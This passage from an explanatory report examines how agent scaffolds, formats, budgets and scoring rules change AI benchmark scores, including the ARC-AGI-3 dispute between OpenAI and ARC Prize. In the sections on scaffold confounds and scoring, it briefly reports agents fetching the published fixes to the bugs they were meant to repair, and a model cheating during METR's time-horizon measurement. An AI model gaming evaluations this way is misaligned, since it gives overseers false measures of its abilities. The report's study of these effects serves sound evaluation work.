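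Suppose scaffold A solves 12 of 20 tasks and scaffold B solves 10. Both solve eight of the tasks, A alone solves four, and B alone solves two. A comes out ahead in about 73% of bootstrap samples and B in 15%, with ties in the other 12%. A lead of two tasks is weak evidence that A is better, because a slightly different set of tasks could have put B ahead.

A share near 50%, like Claude Code's, isn't evidence for either scaffold. Codex's 14.5% is weak evidence for Triframe, about as weak as the evidence for A in the example. Neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%. But the share doesn't measure the size of a difference, so these results don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. METR concludes only that the two products don't make a huge difference.

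METR gave the products some help. It told the agents how many tokens they had left, retried requests that timed out, and read the records of tasks on which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and METR corrected those scores. On the other hand, METR compared each product with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

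The token budget could also have affected the comparison. METR limited Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens and GPT-5 to 16 million in every scaffold, which might have held back a product that uses more tokens. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens and found that the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

Some of the products' failures seemed to come from working unattended. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On another task, it could query a function only a limited number of times, and in several runs it used up most of the queries in a script that didn't print the results. METR thinks extra instructions not to give up early might have moderately improved the products' results.

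METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might work much better in Codex. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon, but a doubling would still matter to most readers. METR's earlier experiments with Claude Code and Codex, on three other models, found no major improvement either.

### The GAIA study

Starace found much larger effects on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. He compared ReAct with two scaffolds that add structure. In the first, loosely based on Triframe, the model takes the roles of planner, actor and rater in turn. In the second, the model writes a plan before it receives any tools, then carries it out. Five models attempted each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

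Starace registered his predictions publicly before collecting the data, so he couldn't adjust them to fit the results:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| On the easier questions, at least one model's best and worst scaffolds differ by 10 points or more | Held: Haiku 4.5's differed by 23 points |
| The strongest models depend less on the scaffold | Failed on the harder questions |
| The planner-actor-rater scaffold beats ReAct on the harder questions but not on the easier ones | Held mostly for Anthropic's models; no clear advantage for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 |
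| Planning first helps most on questions with attached documents | Failed |

The largest effect was 28 percentage points, on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. This comparison leaves out runs that crashed because of a bug in the connection to Anthropic's servers. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

Neither figure is clearly right. Counting the crashes as failures penalizes the scaffold for a fault elsewhere. Leaving them out means the scaffolds are no longer tested on quite the same questions. The bug appeared when the model's attempt to fetch a web page failed, so the missing runs may have been harder than average.

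ReAct's different tools may also explain part of the gap. In Starace's statistical model, Opus improves over ReAct by about the same amount in each of the other two scaffolds, which shared one set of tools, so the gap lies where the tools differed. To save money, Starace also switched off the models' private reasoning, which may have made a scaffold with a built-in planning step more useful than usual.

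### Small differences in success, large differences in tokens

The coding study by Vats and Golev used Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks, and gave each agent 15 minutes per task:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
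| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The agents took a similar number of turns in all three scaffolds, so the fortyfold difference in tokens comes mainly from the amount of text at each turn. Some of the difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, since OpenCode's and OpenHands's totals include text that the server had already processed, while Goose reports a single total without a breakdown. Companies usually charge less for repeated text, so the bills probably differed by much less than a factor of 40.

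The success rates come from one run of 50 tasks, so an 8-point gap is a difference of only four tasks. Two runs of the same scaffold could also differ by that much.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and also reran agents with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Swapping the model changed 26%. Scores moved less than this because some tasks went from failure to success and others from success to failure.

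Liu and Han also ran four of the models on a larger set of up to 447 tasks. In eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points with 90% confidence. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, although Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Even Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 did only about 2 points better in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds, and that difference may be due to chance.

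The reruns matter because a single run can suggest a scaffold effect that the combined results don't support. In the first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, the model scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap for that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Small tests can also miss real effects. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would have detected a real gap of 13 points only about half the time.

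A few effects were larger. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. Unlike Claude Code, OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length, and 34 attempts ended that way, nearly all in failure. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, but on the larger set the gap was under 2 points.

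Another of their tests supports the suspicion about Starace's settings. Switching off private reasoning lowered one Qwen model's score on the hard tasks by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, but not in Claude Code or OpenCode. That drop amounts to only about five tasks, but it suggests that a simple scaffold may depend more on the model's own reasoning.

### The largest published gaps

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of long programming tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in SEAL. Zhang and colleagues take these figures from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor. They acknowledge that public results like these come from teams with different engineering budgets and don't isolate what caused the gap.

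They also list the largest gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 percentage points.

SWE-Agent did better than the other scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons on this test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes SWE-Agent as having a command interface made for editing code, while the leaderboard's team built the other as a generalist that could run several unrelated benchmarks. The gaps show how much a model's score can drop when the scaffold suits the work poorly. They are much weaker evidence of how much the choice between two good programming scaffolds matters.

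### How often rankings reverse

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Five models ran in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and Claude and GPT also ran in their developers' own. The researchers reran tasks only after infrastructure failures, and one run per task counted. On the 63 hard command-line tasks they took from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra in one scaffold and trailed it in the others:

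| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |
| Developer's own | 49.2% (Claude Code) | 55.6% (Codex) | −6.3 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, which is less than one standard error if the runs are independent. That could easily be luck, so the evidence that the ranking reverses is weak. There is much stronger evidence that the scaffold changes the size of the gap, which differs by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, or about three standard errors.

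Part of that difference probably arises because PI puts no time limit on commands unless the model sets one. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands. Across all five models, 34 PI runs on two of the benchmarks ended with the agent still waiting for a command that never finished.

OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and it ended 55 runs this way. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without the text of the edit. Only one of the 55 runs earned any credit. Kimi K3's score on OpenHands therefore depends partly on how OpenHands handles this kind of malformed request.

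The developers' own scaffolds were not always best. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex never gave GPT its highest. Still, neither scored more than 8 points below the best scaffold for its model, whereas PI scored 27 points below OpenHands with Claude. On CORE-Bench, too, the developers' scaffolds never scored far below the alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues report ranking reversals from an experiment of their own, described earlier for its cost. They ran three models in a minimal scaffold, an improved one and a full one:

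| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Comparing each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds gives nine cases, and the two models swap order in six of them. Most of these reversals involve gaps of 3 points or less, though, and with 100 tasks and two runs, noise alone could produce several of them.

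Zhang and colleagues also calculate that the scaffold caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model, though they say this ratio isn't universal. They chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and deliberately gave one scaffold far fewer features than another. Almost any test set up this way would make the scaffold look more important than the model.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the scaffold could reverse model rankings within a benchmark. In that study, Codex suited Qwen best but did less well with Kimi, while OpenCode suited all three models tested about equally. An assessor who has to choose one scaffold for many models may prefer something like OpenCode, even if it isn't the best for any of them.

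### Effects that come from something else

A new scaffold often changes the form of the question as well. For example, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested six models on safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored answers in all. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points, but a "map-reduce" scaffold lowered it by 7.3.

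A map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call, and combines the answers. Gringras found that the splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the separate calls answered an open-ended question and a final call had to match their answers to the options.

Gringras ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the question format. This time, the scaffold sent the whole question to the model three times and combined the answers. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers passed both with and without the scaffold. With the options removed, 843 passed without the scaffold and 837 with it. The scaffold made almost no difference, while removing the options raised the pass rate by about 6 percentage points. On individual benchmarks, the format changed scores by as much as 20 points. Some of that change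 may come from the scoring, because Gringras used a different scoring method for each format.

Map-reduce also affected models differently. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, it lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Format also affects results on ordinary knowledge tests. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ranked 12 models under 26 configurations, which differed in details such as whether answer letters had brackets around them. Four of the models each came first under at least one configuration. The two that won most often usually did so by a clear margin, around 100 questions or more out of 3,679. "Harness" in the title means the test settings, not a program that runs an agent, so the study is not evidence about agents.

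Connecting a scaffold to a benchmark can also introduce errors. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five scaffolds in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the test and 73.4% when fully connected. That difference is larger than any effect of a working scaffold in the studies above. An assessor who sees a gap of 30 or 40 points between scaffolds should therefore suspect a broken connection before concluding that one design is better.

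Some scaffolds also give the model access to the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the internet, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Otherwise, a scaffold with a good search tool could have scored higher without making the model any better at programming.

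Budgets are hard to equalise across scaffolds. Vats and Golev limited Goose and OpenHands to 40 turns, but OpenCode had no turn-limit setting, so it could continue until time ran out. Between 12% and 29% of its runs went past 40 turns, though most of those were failing anyway. Zhang and colleagues gave all three of their scaffolds 50 steps, but the most elaborate one also checked its work at every step, so it may have used more computation. An equal token budget favours scaffolds that send little text. If an assessor has to choose between equal budgets and ample ones, it is better to give every agent more than it needs and check that its results have levelled off, as METR did with Claude Code.

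Scoring rules can matter more than the choice of scaffold. Gringras checked what would have happened had he identified refusals by searching for keywords instead of having a model judge the answers. Four of his five exploratory findings about refusals would have been invented, reversed or exaggerated.

In an extreme case, METR's June 2026 estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. By comparison, METR doubted that using Codex would more than double the time horizon, even in the case it considered most likely to favour Codex. Assessors should spend at least as long deciding what counts as a success as they do choosing a scaffold.

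### When the effect is large or small

The scaffold matters most when it does something the model can't do reliably by itself. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested small models that run on a laptop. A model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Wang and Huang's own scaffold, and 0.271 in the best of three others. The model often did little or nothing in the other scaffolds. Of 54 runs, 53 stopped within two minutes, although the agent had at least 90.

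Mingbird checks the files in the working folder and rejects any claim that the task is complete if the checks fail. Switching off most of these checks lowered the score by 0.152 in a separate experiment. Wang and Huang wrote the scaffold, the tasks and the scoring rules, which is a reason for caution, but Mingbird kept its lead on 18 tasks they hadn't used during development. With a model twice the size, its lead over the best rival shrank to 0.07 and could have been due to chance.

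Starace found that the scaffold mattered more as Anthropic's models improved, at least on his harder questions. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, suggests that this pattern depends partly on scoring. With a pass mark of 0.8, stronger models varied less between scaffolds (correlation −0.73). When only full marks counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is negligible with ten models. A good scaffold may help a weak model get most of a task right, and even a strong model may still need help with the last few details.

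Effects were also large when the scaffold was poorly suited to the task, as with the generalist on SWE-bench Verified, or when one setting conflicted with how a model tends to behave. Such conflicts are hard to predict. OpenCode's handling of overlong replies lowered one Qwen model's score by 8 to 9 points, but the same scaffold did very well with a DeepSeek model. An assessor can find these conflicts by looking for runs that end at a limit or after a repeated error, and they are often easy to fix.

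Results differed least between well-maintained, general-purpose scaffolds running capable models on programming tasks with enough time and tokens, as in METR's test and most of Liu and Han's comparisons. Under these conditions, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold. Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points with the same model, and twelve models differed by 16.8 points in the same scaffold.

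Scaffolds that score about the same can still differ a lot in cost. On the 45 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. For Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

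## Is a minimal scaffold neutral? The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

An assessor can give every model the same scaffold and still favour some of them. If the scaffold lacks a feature that one developer's models depend on, its absence will lower their scores more than those of other models. In 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize argued over whether this had happened on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC-AGI-3's squared score heavily penalises extra moves, but not thinking between moves. A scaffold that discards the model's earlier findings can therefore lower the score a lot by causing the agent to repeat experiments, even if the agent still finishes the level.

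The human baseline seems to have changed during the year. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize now describes it as the median among the players who completed the level. The median is easier to match, which may be why The Decoder reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6, half the figure in ARC Prize's paper.

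### What the model could see

OpenAI began with ARC Prize's published analysis of how GPT-5.5 failed. ARC Prize had written a strategy for each public game and had Codex and Claude Code compare the model's recorded reasoning with that strategy. OpenAI then read some of the records for its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model spent a long time on each move and made little progress, and OpenAI traced much of this to two features of the scaffold.

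The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and insights behind them. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most the last 42 boards.

OpenAI rebuilt the scaffold with retained reasoning and compaction. In an invented game, suppose the model works out privately at move 3 that a blue switch turns a bridge, and its visible reply says only "Trying the blue switch". By move 60, the two scaffolds would give it different information:

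| | Official scaffold | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion about the bridge | Gone since move 4 | Still there, or in a summary if compaction kept it |
| The visible note from move 3 | Gone, with the other old messages | Still there, or in a summary |
| The boards from the first moves | Gone | Still there, or in a summary |
| The latest boards | About 40 | All those since the last summary |

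With the official scaffold, the model can see that it pressed the switch at move 45 and that the bridge turned, but it has to work out the rule again. It may press the switch a few more times to confirm it, and each press lowers its score.

The official scaffold does allow the model to remember things by writing them in its replies. For example, the model could write "blue switch turns bridge" and repeat the note before the old message disappears. The scaffold therefore favours models that write down what they learn, and OpenAI's training does less to encourage that habit.

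This also makes it harder to diagnose a model's weaknesses from the records. If a model doesn't apply a lesson from one level to the next, it may never have learned the lesson, or the scaffold may have deleted it. To tell which, an analyst would have to check whether the model stated the lesson in its private reasoning earlier in the game.

### OpenAI's experiment in July

On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold and 38.3% with the two settings on. With the settings on, it also used about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move and so thought for less time. It solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set, which is still higher than Sol's score.

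Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from different games. ARC Prize tests leading models on a "semi-private" set, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test. OpenAI ran its experiment on the public games, where Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The experiment doesn't show what Sol would have scored on the semi-private games with OpenAI's setup. That would be hard to guess, because ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to do better on the semi-private ones, but Sol did worse on them.

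OpenAI turned on both settings and published only the combined result, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. It also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two limits similar because most of the text is boards, which take about one token per cell. But a token of ordinary prose usually covers several characters, so OpenAI's version had somewhat more room for reasoning and notes.

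François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of the argument in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, which was ARC Prize's original concern. But he considered general settings fair if the developer hadn't created them for ARC-AGI-3 and offered them to all API users, as is the case with retained reasoning and compaction.

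Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each developer's models run with different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. He also said that ARC Prize had gone back and forth with OpenAI about how best to test its models, especially about compaction.

According to The Decoder, the two sides disagreed about whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's, and the question remained open. If ARC Prize did use the older interface, the models didn't get the same treatment. A scaffold can send every model the same prompt and still preserve more of one model's work than another's, because the developers' interfaces handle the conversation differently. An assessor should therefore check what reaches each model at a later step, as well as what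 the scaffold's code sends.

### ARC Prize's results in September

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games in both kinds of scaffold. It calls the minimal one the Standard harness. The other, the Provider Adapter harness, uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

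| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

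This is better evidence than OpenAI's experiment because the games were not public and the organisation that ran the test had defended the minimal scaffold. Each score probably comes from a single run, but all six differences are in the same direction and the smallest is 36 points.

The best-known pair of scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap is 35.9 points for max effort and 45.1 points for high effort. The adapter's scores are so close together that its best may be partly due to luck, but using another of them would change the gap little.

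Reasoning effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has to work out the game again on every turn needs to think hard each time, while a model with a good memory can use what it worked out earlier. But the adapter's scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for improvement, so effort might help more on harder games.

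The bottom row fits the explanation less well. With effort set to "none", the model should have little or no private reasoning to retain, but the adapter still added 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history, probably accounts for most of that gain. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately either.

In the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize offers no explanation, and chance could explain part of the difference, since each setting was run only once. A model without private reasoning may also do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, a little private reasoning could lower the score by moving useful thoughts into text that the scaffold deletes. The replies from the two runs could be read to check this.

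Among the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds, including public games, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. The run with no reasoning effort in the Standard harness was the most expensive of all twelve. Less thinking per move doesn't save money if the agent makes many more moves and rereads the history each time.

Astra did well in the Standard harness by previous standards, partly, it seems, because it takes good notes. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. Other models had done something similar, but less precisely. Since Astra is also stronger in other ways, nobody can tell from the scores how much of its lead over Sol comes from better notes.

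### Two questions and a mixed comparison

According to ARC Prize, its Standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same simple interface and must decide for themselves what to write down, while its Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now describes both harnesses in its testing policy and commits to labelling each result.

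That distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the original case for the minimal scaffold. ARC Prize wanted AI systems and people to face the same procedure, and people who play the games can remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. In that respect, the adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness.

ARC Prize could reply that the Standard harness lets a model keep anything it writes down, and that outsiders can read those notes. ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves. A researcher who wants to understand how a model learned a game may therefore prefer the Standard harness, even if its score is less representative of what the model can do.

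The labels matter because people had already mixed up the scores. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this mistake. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, which gives 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. That is still a rise of 55 points, but the mixed comparison gives 92, so about 40% of the apparent improvement came from the change of scaffold.

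News coverage had a similar problem in July, when The Decoder reported that Sol had beaten Anthropic's Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%. These scores don't show which model plays better, because Opus 5's came from the semi-private games with the official scaffold, while Sol's came from the public games with OpenAI's scaffold.

Comparisons with human performance also need to state which scaffold was used. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize names the adapter when it explains this result, but not in the summary at the top of its post. Someone who reads only the summary could easily assume the result holds for the Standard harness, where the same model at the same effort scored 62.7%.

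ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* could be clearer. According to its notes, results may come from either harness, and only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run appear. Astra's twelve runs appear even though each cost more than that, so either the note is out of date or ARC Prize has made an exception.

### The missing results for other developers

To find out whether the Standard harness favours one developer, an assessor needs Standard and Provider Adapter scores for models from at least two developers. As of early October 2026, the only models with both scores published are Astra and Sol, both from OpenAI. ARC Prize doesn't seem to have published a Provider Adapter result for any other company's model.

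Outsiders have reported very high scores for Opus 5 with other scaffolds, but these don't fill the gap. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by Strands Agents, which supplies open-source software for building agents, compares the supplier's own 99.95% with the official 30.16%. The 99.95% is self-reported, and the post doesn't mention any check by ARC Prize.

The post doesn't name the set of games, but it says the agent wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 25 games in the public set, so Strands Agents almost certainly used those. The official 30.16% comes from the semi-private set. Strands Agents also gave the model a command line, a search tool and a log of the game, none of which it had in the official test. The two scores therefore come from different games, tools and memory setups. The post doesn't report the cost.

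The Strands Agents scaffold isn't a Provider Adapter in ARC Prize's sense either. It follows Fox and colleagues' log-file design and starts a new agent for each round of planning, so its score, even if correct, doesn't measure Anthropic's own memory features. It also includes code to display the game boards and send moves in the right format. Chollet's rule against scaffolds with knowledge of the benchmark's format might therefore exclude it, although the underlying software is general. TNW reports that Nvidia built a scaffold in which Opus 5 cleared every level, but that result raises the same question about which games were used.

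The log-file design suggests another way to treat developers alike, since it can serve as a common scaffold that gives models from both OpenAI and Anthropic a usable memory without relying on any developer's private features. The disadvantage for ARC Prize is that the model needs tools to search the log, and the human players had no tools.

### Same treatment and same effect

The results so far show that a scaffold can be the same for every model and still hide most of what a particular model can do. They don't show that it hides more for OpenAI's models than for others. Consider the scores at high effort, the only level at which ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on these games:

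| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | No published result |

If Opus 5 scored about 75% in an adapter with Anthropic's features, both models would gain 45 points, and the Standard harness would have measured the gap between them correctly. If it scored 40%, the Standard harness would have lowered Astra's score much more than Opus 5's, and OpenAI could reasonably say that the comparison was unfair to its models. Even a complete table would need to be read with some care, because effort levels with the same name may mean different amounts of thinking at different companies.

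A score of 99% would be harder to interpret. Opus 5 would have gained 69 points and Astra 45, but Astra had only 45 left to gain. The Standard harness might have held Opus 5 back more than Astra, or the games might be too easy to separate the two models once both can remember what they have done. ARC Prize could avoid this problem by comparing the number of moves. The score for a level stops rising once the agent matches the human baseline, so two models with nearly perfect scores can still differ a lot in how many moves they need.

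OpenAI's Astra leads in the Standard harness, but it could still be at a disadvantage there, so its lead doesn't show that the harness is neutral either. Astra's large gain in the adapter doesn't prove that training with retained reasoning made it dependent on that feature, since a model trained another way might gain just as much from a better memory. Testing OpenAI's explanation would require comparing models trained with and without retained reasoning, and turning on retained reasoning and compaction one at a time.

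Cost is one reason such tests are rare. Astra's twelve runs cost about $359,000 at list prices, including almost $60,000 for the two at high effort. An assessor with less money could start with a few games and an open model, where it can control exactly what stays in the context window. That would help separate the effects of the two settings, but comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would still require someone, such as ARC Prize, to run Anthropic's models with Anthropic's own memory features.

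## Whether training or scaffolding drives progress

Agents score far higher on most tests than they did two years ago. Some of the improvement comes from training, which changes the model, and some from better scaffolds, which people can add to a model that already exists. An assessor needs to know how much comes from each, because the answer affects which scaffold he should use and how long his result will stay valid. There are three main possibilities:

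- **Training does most of the work.** A simple scaffold then brings out nearly everything a model can do, and the result stays roughly right for as long as the model is in use. The assessor should put his effort into testing each new model.
- **Scaffolds add a lot.** A model that fails a hacking test in January may pass it in December because someone has written a better scaffold. The assessor needs strong elicitation, and he has to retest old models as scaffolds improve.
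- **Developers train models to fit particular scaffolds.** Even a good scaffold will then understate a model that trained in a different one. The assessor should test each model in its developer's scaffold, or in one with the same main features.

All three could be partly true, and the mix could differ between programming and, say, web research.

### METR's experiment in 2024

METR tried to separate the effects of training and scaffolding in March 2024, using models that are now very old. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers to repair, two easy hacking exercises and questions that required estimates or web searches. It had not used these tasks in its earlier development work. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens.

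They first ran GPT-4 from before post-training (the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions) and two later releases in the same basic scaffold. They then kept the June 2023 release and tried it in three more elaborate scaffolds. One used OpenAI's structured tool calls, the next added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, and the last also used a second model to choose among possible actions.

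| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training | Basic | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Basic | 30% (±6) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Most elaborate | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold did with the same model.

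The 8-point gain is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be anything from about zero to 16 points. METR also gave reasons its estimates might be too high. It picked tasks of a suitable difficulty for these agents and included some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo solved at least one of their tasks, which probably exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and better prompts might have reduced the apparent benefit of post-training.

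Other reasons suggest that the estimates were too low. The tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI had probably done less work and left more easy improvements to be made. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's interface, and it hadn't tried several obvious techniques, such as training them on human demonstrations. It expected that substantial improvements were still possible.

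METR also never ran the raw model in the elaborate scaffolds, so nobody knows whether those scaffolds could have replaced some of OpenAI's post-training.

### The spread on SWE-bench Verified

Newer evidence comes from published SWE-bench Verified scores that Guo and colleagues collected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across six scaffolds. The later models Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, taken together, ranged from 73.2% to 77.6% across three. Based on these scores, better models appear to depend less on their scaffolds.

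Percentage points can mislead here, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to gain. A common remedy is to compare log-odds. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: the odds rise from 0.51 to 1.16, a difference of about 0.83 in log-odds.
- Opus 4 and 4.5: the odds rise from 2.73 to 3.46, a difference of about 0.24.

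The narrowing therefore survives the conversion. For comparison, OpenAI's post-training in METR's experiment was worth about 2.1 on this scale, and METR's scaffolds about 0.36. But the individual scores are less convincing than the two ranges:

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (June 2024) | 33.6% | | |
| SWE-agent with tools | 49.0% | 73.2% | |
| Agentless | 50.8% | | |
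| AutoCodeRover | 51.8% | | |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | | 77.6% |
| PatchPilot | 53.6% | | |
| mini-SWE-agent | | 67.6% | 76.8% |

Opus 4 scored 73.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 77.6%, so the narrow range reflects differences between models as well as between scaffolds. The narrowing remains when the models are separated, since Opus 4's two scores differ by 0.27 in log-odds and Opus 4.5's by 0.05, but two scaffolds per model are too few to show much.

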